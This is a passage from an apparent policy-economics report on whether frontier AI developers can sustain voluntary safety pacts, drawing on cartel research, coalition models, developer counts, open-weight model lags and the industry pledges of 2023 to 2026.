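Price-fixing cartels are a harder test of cooperation between firms, because members have a lot to gain by cheating and can't ask a court to enforce the agreement. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) surveys the research on them. Across the studies it reviews, cartels lasted about five years on average, but many collapsed quickly, while others survived for five to ten years or longer. Cheating ended some of them, but the bigger problems were new entrants and the difficulty of adjusting an agreement when market conditions changed.

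This record shows that companies can keep a costly promise for years without legal enforcement, even when they have to do it in secret. But the problems that most often troubled cartels would be severe for AI developers, because each new generation of models changes what the members of a pact can do and what their rivals can offer. A pact that specified particular tests might need renegotiating every few months, and each renegotiation would give a dissatisfied member a chance to leave.

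Researchers have struggled to find evidence in cartel records that small groups have the expected advantage. Fonseca and Normann quote Levenstein and Suslow's conclusion that there is "no simple relationship between industry concentration and the likelihood of collusion". Posner noted in 1970 that many known cartels were in industries not considered highly concentrated, and Hay and Kelley found in 1974 that larger groups often conspired. In a later study of 81 international cartels, Levenstein and Suslow found that the number of members had no significant effect on a cartel's stability. However, at least one other statistical analysis found that cartels lasted longer in more concentrated industries.

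These findings seem to contradict the experiments, but Fonseca and Normann argue that both can be right. Researchers can study a cartel only if firms decided to form one and the authorities then detected and prosecuted it. Two firms that can keep prices high without talking have little reason to risk a fine by forming a cartel, so their industry may be highly collusive yet never appear in the records.

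The price game shows how strong this effect could be. Talking raised the average price by 43 points for two firms, 75 for four, 62.5 for six and 54 for eight. If forming a cartel carried an expected fine equivalent to 60 points, only groups of four and six would form cartels on these averages. Court records would then contain no cartels of two, even though pairs kept prices higher than any other group, with or without the chat. In the quantity game, the total gain from talking kept rising up to six firms, so cartels would be most common among the largest groups. The lack of a clear pattern in cartel records is therefore weak evidence against an advantage for small numbers.

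Selection also affects the figures on how long cartels last, though the direction of the bias is unclear. An agreement that collapsed after a few months may have left no evidence, so the average for known cartels could be too high. But a raid can end a cartel that would have continued for years, and the most successful cartels may never have been caught, so the average could also be too low.

Members of a safety pact wouldn't have to hide it from the authorities if competition law allowed it. They could meet openly, publish their commitments and hire auditors, which price fixers must do secretly or not at all. But a working cartel raises its members' profits immediately, which gives them a reason to keep repairing it. Members of a safety pact would pay for tests and delays from the start, and might never know if these precautions had prevented an accident.

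## Market data: how many frontier developers there are and what keeps the number low

The models and experiments in the earlier sections suggest that cooperation becomes difficult somewhere between three and six players, and Selten puts the dividing line at five. The number of frontier developers can be above or below five, depending on how far behind the leader a company can be and still count as one.

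### Counting by capability and by computing power

A strict count of frontier developers includes only companies that have at some point had the world's best model. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for almost a year after its release in March 2023. Another 17 models had taken the lead by June 2026, all from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

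Counted by resources, there are five frontier developers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists the largest as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), a review of the second quarter of 2026 in the newsletter Second Thoughts, also found that only five companies had been able to spend the billions of dollars that a cutting-edge model costs.

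A third approach is to count every company whose best model is within some number of points of the top ECI score. In June 2026, the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic scored about 161, and those from Google and Meta about 155. Four Chinese developers followed, with Alibaba and Z.ai at 153, Moonshot at 151 and DeepSeek just under 150, and xAI scored 149.

The table's last column uses the game in which companies choose how much to do and a stable pact has at most three members (see the section on coalition theory).

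| Counting rule | Developers | Number | Share of the possible gain a stable pact secures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 1 point of the top ECI score, June 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic | 2 | 100% |
| Has set an ECI record, March 2023 to June 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | 3 | 100% |
| Within 7 points | The same three and Meta | 4 | 67% |
| Largest users of computing power | The same four and xAI | 5 | 45% |
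| Within 10 points | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba, Z.ai, Moonshot | 7 | 24% |
| Within 13 points | The same seven, DeepSeek and xAI | 9 | 15% |
| Adding ByteDance and Mistral | | 11 | 10% |

The last row gives the most generous count. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview was the top Chinese model in a March 2026 ranking based on users' preferences. The row also includes Mistral as the strongest European developer.

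The larger counts are approximate because each score has a margin of error of several points. Still, the choice of rule affects who would be in a pact. The five largest users of computing power include xAI but not four Chinese companies whose best models scored slightly higher than xAI's.

The right cut-off probably depends on how long the pact is meant to last. GPT-5 scored 150 when it took the lead in August 2025, so the seven developers within 10 points had all passed the level that the world's best model had reached ten months earlier. Companies that far behind pose little threat to a pact that delays releases by three months, but they would have time to catch up with its members if it stopped progress for a year.

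### Counting models instead of companies

Regulators often decide which models to cover by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps, used in training. The European Union's AI Act places extra requirements on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed this threshold by the end of 2028, up from about 30 in April 2025. For a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, it forecasts between 45 and 148 models, up from two.

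These numbers grow so fast because the threshold is fixed while training runs keep getting larger. When Kumar and Manning let the threshold move with the largest run so far, the growth disappears. Their median forecast becomes 14 to 16 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest run, and 6 to 8 within a factor of about three. If each developer released three such models a year, 15 models would come from only five developers.

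The forecast also makes an assumption about what share of all the computation spent on a year's released models went into the largest one, which bears more directly on the number of developers. If the share is a half, at most two companies can train a model that large, and if it is 5%, at most twenty can. Kumar and Manning's historical figures imply room for two companies in 2020, six in 2022, two in 2023 and ten in 2024, so the number crosses Selten's line more than once.

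For 2025 to 2028, the forecast assumes a typical share of about 16%, which leaves room for six companies. But the forecasters chose this distribution because they expected more companies to join the largest developers, so the forecast can't be evidence that more will.

Training computation is also an unreliable guide to which companies matter. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's V4 Pro used slightly less than 10²⁵ FLOP, so it would fall below the EU threshold. It still scored higher than xAI's Grok 4, which is nine months older and may have used 50 times as much computation.

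### What a place at the frontier costs

In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. In 2026, Second Thoughts put the cost of developing a cutting-edge model in the billions. The two figures may cover different expenses, but the increase is too large for that to explain most of it.

Companies also need money to run their models and prepare the next ones. According to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026), OpenAI raised $122 billion and Anthropic $95 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Each sum is close to the roughly $100 billion that all the companies in Epoch AI's *New AI Companies Data Hub* (2025) had together raised a year earlier.

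Google and Meta can pay for AI out of their other businesses, but even their finances are stretched. Together with Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, they spent $230 billion on capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice as much as a year earlier. All of these companies except Microsoft now spend more on capital investments than their businesses generate in cash. Investors may also be growing less willing to provide money. OpenAI raised $11 billion in its latest funding round, but had hoped for $30 billion. If funding became scarce, the number of frontier developers could fall.

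Most of this money goes on chips and the data centres that house them. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had computing capacity equal to about 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, and that Anthropic probably had more than a million. A newcomer would struggle to assemble anything similar. Epoch AI also estimates that Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle control about two-thirds of the world's AI computing power. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5%. Heffernan cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the five American companies will spend about $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related investment in 2026, and China's largest technology companies about $102 billion.

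Data centres also need land and a great deal of electricity, which developers can't always get quickly even when they have the money. Local opposition could make both harder to get, since many candidates in the American elections of November 2026 campaigned against data centres.

Skilled staff are the other scarce input. By 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic had grown from small startups into companies with thousands of employees, though both were still smaller than Google DeepMind. Meta's experience suggests that a well-funded company can still fail to build an effective team. Second Thoughts blamed dysfunction and leadership changes for Meta's failure to produce a cutting-edge general model, and saw no obvious reason to expect it to produce one.

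That judgement no longer holds. Meta's Muse Spark, released in April 2026, came within a point of Google's best model on the ECI. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that publishes a separate index, ranked Meta third among developers, behind Anthropic and OpenAI. A rich company can reach the frontier even after years of disappointing results, so today's leaders would be unwise to ignore such companies when making a pact.

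### How many developers the market can support

Training a model costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion. When such fixed costs are high compared with sales, only a few firms can recover them. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), Vipra and Korinek argued that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, where one firm can supply everyone more cheaply than several could. They expected much stronger competition among less capable models. Their 2024 paper, *Concentrating Intelligence*, described fierce competition among the leading developers too, but said economies of scale might still concentrate the market later.

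No monopoly has appeared so far, and growing demand is one likely reason. In Selten's market without a cartel, demand and fixed costs together limit the number of firms. Let S be the size of the market and F the fixed cost of each firm. With N firms, each earns S/(N + 1)² before paying its fixed cost, so all of them can survive only if this is at least F. S must therefore be at least 9 times F for two firms, 36 times F for five, and 121 times F for ten. Going from five firms to ten takes more than three times the demand because each new firm also pushes down the price.

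Understanding AI reports that revenue across the AI sector rose 4.2-fold in the year to October 2026, to an annual rate of $345 billion, while the five technology companies' capital spending rose about 2.2-fold. If these figures measured S and F, then by this formula a market that had just enough room for five developers a year ago would now have room for seven. This is a very rough illustration, since much of the capital spending pays for serving customers and the revenue figure covers more than the developers' own sales.

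The extra room may not bring in more firms, because developers compete partly by training larger and more expensive models and can respond to higher revenue by raising F. Revenue is also very unevenly spread. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

Frontier developers can face strong competition even when there are few of them. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints in the AI supply chain, repeats the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that concentration is an unreliable measure of market power, because efficient firms may simply have won more customers. Ramp's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026), which uses spending data from a payments company, found that the average price of AI output fell by 21% in a single month and that 1% of businesses provide 80% of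 OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue. A developer that delayed a release could therefore lose a large part of its income if a few big customers switched to a rival.

### Whether each developer decides for itself

The counts above treat every company as a separate decision-maker, but the companies depend on many of the same suppliers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. Google therefore supplies one of its main competitors, in which it has also invested.

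Further up the supply chain, there are even fewer suppliers. Nvidia's Blackwell chips provided about 73% of the world's estimated capacity for running AI agents in mid-2026, according to Epoch AI figures reported in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). Google's newest chips provided another 14%. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced chips that American technology companies buy.

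These suppliers could strengthen a safety pact. If the main cloud companies agreed to withhold capacity from any developer that left, leaving would carry the kind of penalty that holds large coalitions together. However, the suppliers earn more when developers train and run more models, so they have little reason to help enforce a slowdown. They would find it easier to support a pact on testing, because testing also uses computing power.

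Shared investors could also reduce the effective number of players. Nvidia, for example, has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. An investor with stakes in several developers gains when one developer's testing protects the others. In the five-company game with b = 0.4, a company that tests alone loses 0.6 and gives the other four a total of 1.6. It would test without any pact if its owners made it value its rivals' gains at least 37.5% as much as its own. Small shareholdings are very unlikely to have that much influence, especially over companies whose founders and managers want to win. The overlap may grow, however, once Anthropic and OpenAI go public, as both plan to, because large funds tend to buy shares across a whole industry.

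Governments could reduce the number of independent decision-makers much further. Of the nine developers within 13 points of the top score, five are American and four are Chinese. Suppose that each test costs the developer running it 1 and is worth 0.4 to each of the nine. Without government involvement, only three would form a pact. But if each government could give orders to its own companies and cared about their combined gain, an American test would be worth 2 to the American companies and a Chinese test 1.6 to the Chinese companies. Both values exceed the cost, so both governments would require testing even without a treaty, and all nine companies would test.

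This calculation leaves out the rivalry between the two countries. A government that mainly wants its own companies to stay ahead may discourage them from slowing down, which turns the problem into the two-country race that the RAND report describes. Going from nine decision-makers to two would help only if both cared enough about avoiding accidents relative to winning.

### How often the lead changes hands

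The top position on the ECI changes quickly. Among the models that have led since GPT-4, the median time at the top was about seven weeks, and none lasted 100 days. Companies replace their own models at a similar pace. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, had moved to version 5.1 by early September, and published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) on 9 November.

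These figures exaggerate how often one company overtakes another. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days in late 2024, and OpenAI's own o1 then led for another 98, so the company was on top for 194 days in a row. OpenAI also replaced its own leading model twice in 2025, when GPT-5 overtook o3-pro and GPT-5 Pro then overtook GPT-5. Epoch AI also counts any higher score as a new lead, even if the difference is within the margin of error.

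The same three companies set every record for more than three years, though the order among them changed. That stability should make negotiation easier, because the leading companies have had time to learn how the others behave, and each has reason to expect to face the same rivals next year. The places just below them are less settled, as Meta's rise shows.

A leading company that alone held back its next model for three months of testing would probably lose the lead before the tests were finished, because three months is nearly twice the median time at the top. A pact that delayed every company equally would remove this fear, but the companies might still disagree about when it should begin. The current leader would want to start immediately, while a rival with a better model almost ready would want to release that model before the pact began.

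## Entrants and open-weight developers: whether they bring back the many-player problem

Most of the coalition models so far fix the number of companies, but new companies keep reaching the frontier or coming close to it. A newcomer may become a free rider, which a pact can survive. It may also make the pact less valuable to its members, so that they need more partners to make it worthwhile, and the pact can't last if it becomes worthless to them. If the newcomer publishes its model weights, it also gives capabilities to people whom no pact can enrol.

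### What an entrant does to an existing pact

The linear game from the section on coalition theory illustrates the difference, again with invented numbers. If a test costs 1 and its benefit to each company, b, is 0.22, the smallest profitable coalition (k*) has five members, so in an industry of five companies, all of them join.

Suppose five more companies arrive and b stays the same. The original five keep testing because each still gains 0.1 from the pact, so the pact survives, but it now covers only half of the companies. Each newcomer gains 1.1 without testing. The ten companies together gain 6 out of a possible 12.

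Now suppose only one company enters, but its entry lowers b to 0.19, which raises k* to six. The original five would each lose 0.05 by continuing the pact without the newcomer, so the pact survives only if the newcomer joins.

| | Five companies, b = 0.22 | Ten companies, b = 0.22 | Six companies, b = 0.19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members needed (k*) | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Gain per member | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.14 |
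| Gain per outsider | no outsiders | 1.1 | no outsiders |
| Group's gain | 0.5 | 6 | 0.84 |
| Gain if every company tested | 0.5 | 12 | 0.84 |

With these payoffs, the sixth company would join, because it gains 0.14 as a member and nothing if the pact collapses. But a real newcomer might trust its own safety work more than the others do, or its government might forbid it to sign. If b fell to 0.16, k* would be seven, so six companies could not form a pact.

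A newcomer could lower b by taking customers from the other companies, since a company with a smaller business has less to lose when an accident discredits the whole industry. It could also offer a dangerous capability without precautions, in which case each test by the other companies would prevent less harm.

Even when b doesn't change, entry can weaken a pact in a way the usual stability test misses. In the five-company industry, nobody could replace a member that left. With ten companies, a member might leave in the hope that one of the five outsiders would take its place, because the departing member would then gain 1.1 instead of 0.1. If several members left at once in this hope, the pact would fail.

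Free riding hurts the members more when the companies compete for customers. In the testing example from the section on oligopoly theory, suppose each company earns a profit of 100 when five companies compete and none of them test. A sixth competitor reduces this to 73.5. If the original five then test and the newcomer doesn't, they earn 59.5 each and the newcomer earns 114.8, before counting the value of safety. If each company's testing is worth 4 points to every company, the members end up with 79.5 each, which is more than 73.5, so they keep the pact going. If it is worth 2.5 points, they end up with 72 and stop, although 2.5 points was enough to sustain a pact of all five before the sixth company arrived. The newcomer would again have a reason to join, because a pact of all six would leave each company with 81.3 instead of 73.5.

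### Users who cannot sign

The developer of a closed model can monitor how customers use it, ban some of them, repair its safeguards or withdraw it. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute points out that a developer permanently loses these options when it publishes a model's weights. Users can then remove the safeguards and run copies where nobody can monitor them.

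A pact could include the company that decides whether to release the weights, even though it could not include all these users. Until the release, that company is a single player, like any other developer. Its tests may even be more valuable than a closed developer's, because it can't correct a mistake afterwards.

If the company stays outside the pact, its model makes the members' tests less effective at preventing harm. With five companies and b at 0.4, for example, a stable pact has three members. If an open-weight model makes some accidents possible whatever the five companies do, their tests prevent only part of the harm they used to prevent.

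| Share of the harm that tests still prevent | Benefit b | Members | Group's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.40 | 3 | 3 |
| 80% | 0.32 | 4 | 2.4 |
| 60% | 0.24 | 5 | 1 |
| Below 50% | Below 0.20 | None | 0 |

Membership rises as the pact loses value, until the pact collapses. If an industry's last holdouts join, its pact might therefore be close to collapse.

Many users who can download a model lack the hardware to run it. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechInformed. Even at half a byte per parameter, it takes up about 1.4 trillion bytes of memory, which would fill roughly five of Nvidia's newest chips. Many users will therefore rent access from a hosting company, and hosting companies are few enough for a government to regulate. Moonshot also has some control over them, because its licence requires certain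 businesses that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement. This requirement doesn't apply to organisations that run the model for themselves.

The hardware barrier also falls over time. Epoch AI's topic page *Open-weight models* records an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

### How far behind the followers are

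Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed models by an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025. An update puts the average at four months between January and May 2026. Epoch AI calculates the lag for each day by taking the best open-weight model available and measuring the time since the best closed model was last not clearly better than it.

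This test is lenient. Epoch AI recalculates the scores many times to allow for error, and an open-weight model counts as having caught up if it beats the closed model in at least 5% of the recalculations. If it had to score higher outright, the average lag for 2026 would be six months. Open-weight models also tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones, and companies with closed models don't always release their best. Both facts suggest the true lag is longer.

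In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka measured the lag on the day each model's weights came out. He found shorter lags for Moonshot's recent models than Epoch AI's average. One reason is that the lag is shortest on release day and then grows until a better open-weight model appears. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind by 3 December.

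Hacking ability matters more to a safety pact than general ability. AISI tested two open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, on 70 short tasks and simulated attacks against computer networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier.

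Barry's later measurement, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, covers the newer GLM-5.3 and uses a version of Epoch AI's index for cyber skills.

| Measure | Models or period | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, average (Epoch AI) | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| General ability, average (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| General ability, at release (Raschka) | DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days |
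| | Kimi K3 | 95 days |
| | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| | Amazon Ergo | 175 days |
| Cyber skills (AISI) | Open-weight models of January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Cyber skills (Barry) | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

Open-weight models' lag in cyber skills may have stopped shrinking. AISI warned that its result did not predict whether these models would match the large jumps that closed models made in April 2026. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), got a partial answer in July when they tested Kimi K3 together. CAISI (2026) reported that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. In 41 tasks based on flaws in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained full control of a target, while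 the best American models did so in about half.

These results help to reconcile two news reports about China's progress. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May 2026 that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) observed that Kimi K3 rivalled the leading American models on key benchmarks ten weeks later. Both can be true because Amodei was talking about hacking, where Kimi K3 was still far behind. A follower can take customers from the leaders well before its models have all the dangerous capabilities of theirs.

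The commercial threat from open-weight models has grown. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that produced Anthropic's revenue. Open models can also be cheaper to run. At advertised prices, one run of AISI's simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far. If members of a pact delayed their own models, they would give such rivals time to win customers.

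There are more of these rivals than before. In its evaluation of an earlier Moonshot model, released in November 2025, CAISI had already noted that a growing number of Chinese companies were developing models at the open-weight frontier. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* now lists the phone maker Xiaomi among them. Some rivals are American, including Amazon, which published the weights of Ergo on 1 December 2026. Ergo immediately became the strongest American open-weight model. Amazon owns so much computing power that it is hard to dismiss as a follower that lacks the resources to catch up.

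### What happens if the leaders pause

Suppose the leaders stop improving their models for a year and the followers are four months behind. If the followers continue at their usual pace, they catch up after four months and are eight months ahead by the end of the year. The leaders stay ahead only if the pause is shorter than the lag. By this reasoning, a pact to pause for three months of testing would be fairly safe, but one to stop for a year would be reckless.

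The calculation uses a measure of the past to predict the future. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by an analyst who publishes as scaling01, distinguishes how long ago the leaders reached the followers' present level from how long the followers will need to reach the leaders' present level. All the published lags measure the first. The two are equal only if the followers improve as fast as the leaders did before the pause.

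If the followers slow to half that speed once the leaders stop, they need eight months to close a four-month gap and end the year only two months ahead. If they slow to a third, they catch up just as the pause ends. So whether a year's pause gives away the lead depends heavily on how much of the followers' progress comes from the leaders.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains how followers can reach the leaders' earlier capabilities on their own while the leaders move ahead. Better chips and algorithms keep reducing the cost of training a model to a given standard. An image classifier that cost more than $1,000 to train in 2017 cost $5 in 2021. Falling costs have an access effect, because more developers can afford any given capability, and a performance effect, because the same budget buys a better model. A company with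 a large budget therefore reaches each new capability first, followed by one with a moderate budget and eventually by individuals.

Pilz and colleagues identify an exception for technologies approaching a ceiling beyond which improvement is impossible or useless. Leaders then gain little from cheaper training, and smaller developers catch up. A pause would be a ceiling that the leaders imposed on themselves. They would give up the performance effect, while the access effect would continue to help outsiders.

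If outsiders relied on cheaper training alone, the time they needed to reach such a ceiling would depend on how much less they spent than the leaders. Pilz and colleagues report that, two years after OpenAI trained GPT-3, another company claimed to match it for a tenth of the cost. At that rate, a follower with a tenth of the leaders' budget would need two years to reach the level where the leaders had stopped.

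Actual followers have been much faster. By Epoch AI's estimates, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 used about a tenth as much computation as OpenAI's GPT-5 but came within two points of its score less than six months later. The computation estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, and training may be getting cheaper faster than it did in GPT-3's day. Even so, the difference between six months and two years suggests that followers benefit from the leaders as well as from cheaper computing.

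### Learning from the leaders

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers three ways a developer with a tenth of the leaders' computing power might compete with them. It could copy their methods, train on their models' outputs, or find better methods before they do, and only the last would let it overtake them.

Competitors can copy new methods quickly. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other companies produced their own within months. Just knowing that something works helps a competitor, and researchers who change companies, for instance from OpenAI to the French developer Mistral, take more detailed knowledge with them. But the leaders also learn from open developers, since they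 can read everything those developers publish.

Training on a stronger model's outputs, which developers loosely call distillation, favours followers more clearly. Developers have used about 4 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of DeepSeek-R1's output to give smaller models much of its reasoning ability. Anthropic has accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens. Several leading Chinese developers dispute that their progress depends on distillation.

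Distillation gives followers large but limited gains. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 94% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 97% for R1 itself. On a harder mathematics test, the scores were 73% and 80%, and a version with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 29%. Epoch AI's essay tentatively concludes that distillation lets a follower get close to the leaders with several times less computation, though probably not ten times less. A follower also has to build its own system for training models by trial and error, because distillation alone is unlikely to produce broad reasoning skills.

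During a pause, the followers could keep copying until they reached the leaders' last published models. After that they would have no better model to learn from, and would have to find their own methods with less computing power than the leaders. Their progress would probably slow just as they were about to take the lead. It wouldn't necessarily stop, since a company that has caught up can use its own best model to help develop the next one.

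Whether followers caught up would also depend on what the members agreed to hold back. If the members stopped training but kept selling their current models, followers could use those models to catch up. If they kept training but withheld new models from the public, followers would have nothing new to distil, and the members' real lead would grow in secret. Withholding new models would do less commercial harm to the companies than stopping training, but it would not reduce the risk of accidents inside their own laboratories.

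Followers can catch up quickly, but it is hard to tell how much of their progress comes from copying the leaders. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro reached the level of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in 64 days. If all the leaders had stopped releasing models when Fable 5.1 came out in early September, Moonshot might still have caught up before a three-month pause ended. But Moonshot could have learned from models the leaders released during those 64 days, which a pause would have prevented.

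Distillation may also explain why Kimi K3 did better on general tests than at hacking, as The Decoder suggested. The public versions of the leading American models have safeguards against dangerous cyber requests, so followers can copy less hacking skill from their outputs. If this is right, a pact could slow the spread of a dangerous capability without stopping followers from learning useful ones.

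### Whether followers can afford to keep up

Developers that copy the leaders still have to pay for research. MiniMax and Z.ai use much more computation for experiments than for the final training of their models. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the two combined. Under an agreement with Alibaba, Moonshot reportedly uses about 20,000 Nvidia chips, a substantial part of its capacity, while OpenAI has the equivalent of more than a million.

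Chips are also becoming harder for Chinese companies to get. They had been renting computing power from data centres elsewhere in Asia, but the US government has tightened its rules on such rentals. Tom's Hardware relays a Reuters report that Z.ai has postponed releases as a result. Huawei's next AI chip is meant to replace some of this capacity, but its peak speed is a twenty-fifth of the speed of Nvidia's newest chip. Anthropic has also strengthened its defences against distillation. Tom's Hardware estimates that these obstacles could lengthen the Chinese lag to nine months, but doesn't show how it arrived at that number.

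A nine-month lag would allow a longer pause. It would still be within the range that Epoch AI reports for 2023 to early 2026, when Chinese models trailed American ones by four to 14 months, and by seven on average. A pact that relied on export controls to keep followers behind would also depend on a policy its members don't set. American officials have accused Moonshot of illegally acquiring Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips, so the controls may not be fully effective, and China may eventually produce enough chips of its own.

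Some developers have stopped publishing the weights of their best models. Alibaba, whose open-weight models were among the most popular, offers its larger Qwen 4 model only through its own service. Meta argued for openness in 2024 but released Muse Spark as a closed model in 2026, though it has said it will eventually publish versions of its new models. Baidu, by contrast, gave up its commitment to closed models after the success of DeepSeek-R1.

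A developer that closes its best model keeps control over how people use it and can still correct mistakes after release. This solves the problem of users who can't sign the pact, but it doesn't make the developer join if it is unwilling to.

### Whether the pact needs the followers

A pact may not need every follower if the worst dangers arise only in the most capable models. Pilz and colleagues expect that most dangerous capabilities will first appear in models from the companies that spend most on computing. They conclude that overseeing these companies would address the most severe risks "at least for a time". In the linear game, the followers' tests would then have little value to anyone, so the pact would lose little by leaving the followers out.

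How long that remains true depends on the lag. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, when defenders of computer systems can use the best closed models to find weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. Under a pact, the leading developers could extend this time by testing a model and warning defenders before releasing it. Such a pact would be less useful where attack is much easier than defence. Pilz and colleagues give the example of biology, where even a very capable model may not find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker model.

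Some dangers also come from developers outside the frontier. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, for about $1,000 each. The model was six or seven months behind the best closed models in cyber skills. Some specialised biological tools need far less computation than a frontier language model, so their developers might not appear in any count of frontier companies.

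The case for a frontier-only pact is therefore strongest for dangers that only the most capable systems pose, which may include an AI system escaping its developer's control. It is weaker for crimes that a determined person could commit with a model a year behind the frontier. For those crimes, the leaders can gain time by delaying, but they can't decide when the capability becomes public.

American policy has so far left this gap open. In August 2026, the White House told leading American AI companies that it would not apply its new safety testing to open-weight models from their Chinese rivals, according to a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources (*China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, The Straits Times). The testing programme is voluntary and follows a June 2026 executive order that invited companies to submit their most advanced models for review. Amodei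 had asked for mandatory reviews of both open and closed models.

The exemption doesn't stop the government from testing these models. AISI and CAISI published their results for Kimi K3 on 23 July, days before Moonshot's announced date for releasing the weights. They found that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting attacks. Outside testing can warn defenders, but only the developer can decide to delay a release, and Moonshot published the weights despite the findings.

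Supporters of open models argue that restrictions would also hurt defenders. Hugging Face, which hosts many open-weight models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross has said the administration wants to support American open-source AI.

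The exemption removes one possible way for a pact among American companies to put pressure on outsiders. A rule that made access to the American market conditional on testing would have given Moonshot or DeepSeek something to lose by refusing, as the Montreal Protocol's trade sanctions did for countries that stayed out. Regulators could not have recalled weights that people had already downloaded, but they could have applied the rule to the cloud companies that host the models and the businesses that pay for them. Without such a rule, an American developer that submits to testing risks delay while competing with Chinese models that face no such requirement.

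## The developers' own pacts, 2023 to 2026

Between July 2023 and September 2026, AI developers or their employees made five prominent joint statements about safety. None is legally enforceable or carries a penalty.

| Pledge | Who made it | Notable absentees | What the companies promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Seven American companies, then eight more in September | xAI and all Chinese developers | Outside testing and other precautions for future frontier models |
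| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies, including China's Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) | DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot | To publish how they measure risks, and to hold back models whose risks they can't sufficiently reduce |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter, July 2026 | More than 1,200 employees, in their own names | The companies themselves | Nothing |
| Exchange of 12 September 2026 | Leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind | Meta and all Chinese developers | Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI |
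| White House Accord, 29 September 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia | Microsoft, Amazon and all Chinese developers | Internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee |

These signatures differ in how far they commit a company. An employee who signs a letter commits nobody else. A chief executive who endorses a proposal on social media puts the company's reputation behind it, but can withdraw the endorsement a week later. Only a law or a contract would create an enforceable duty.

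### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

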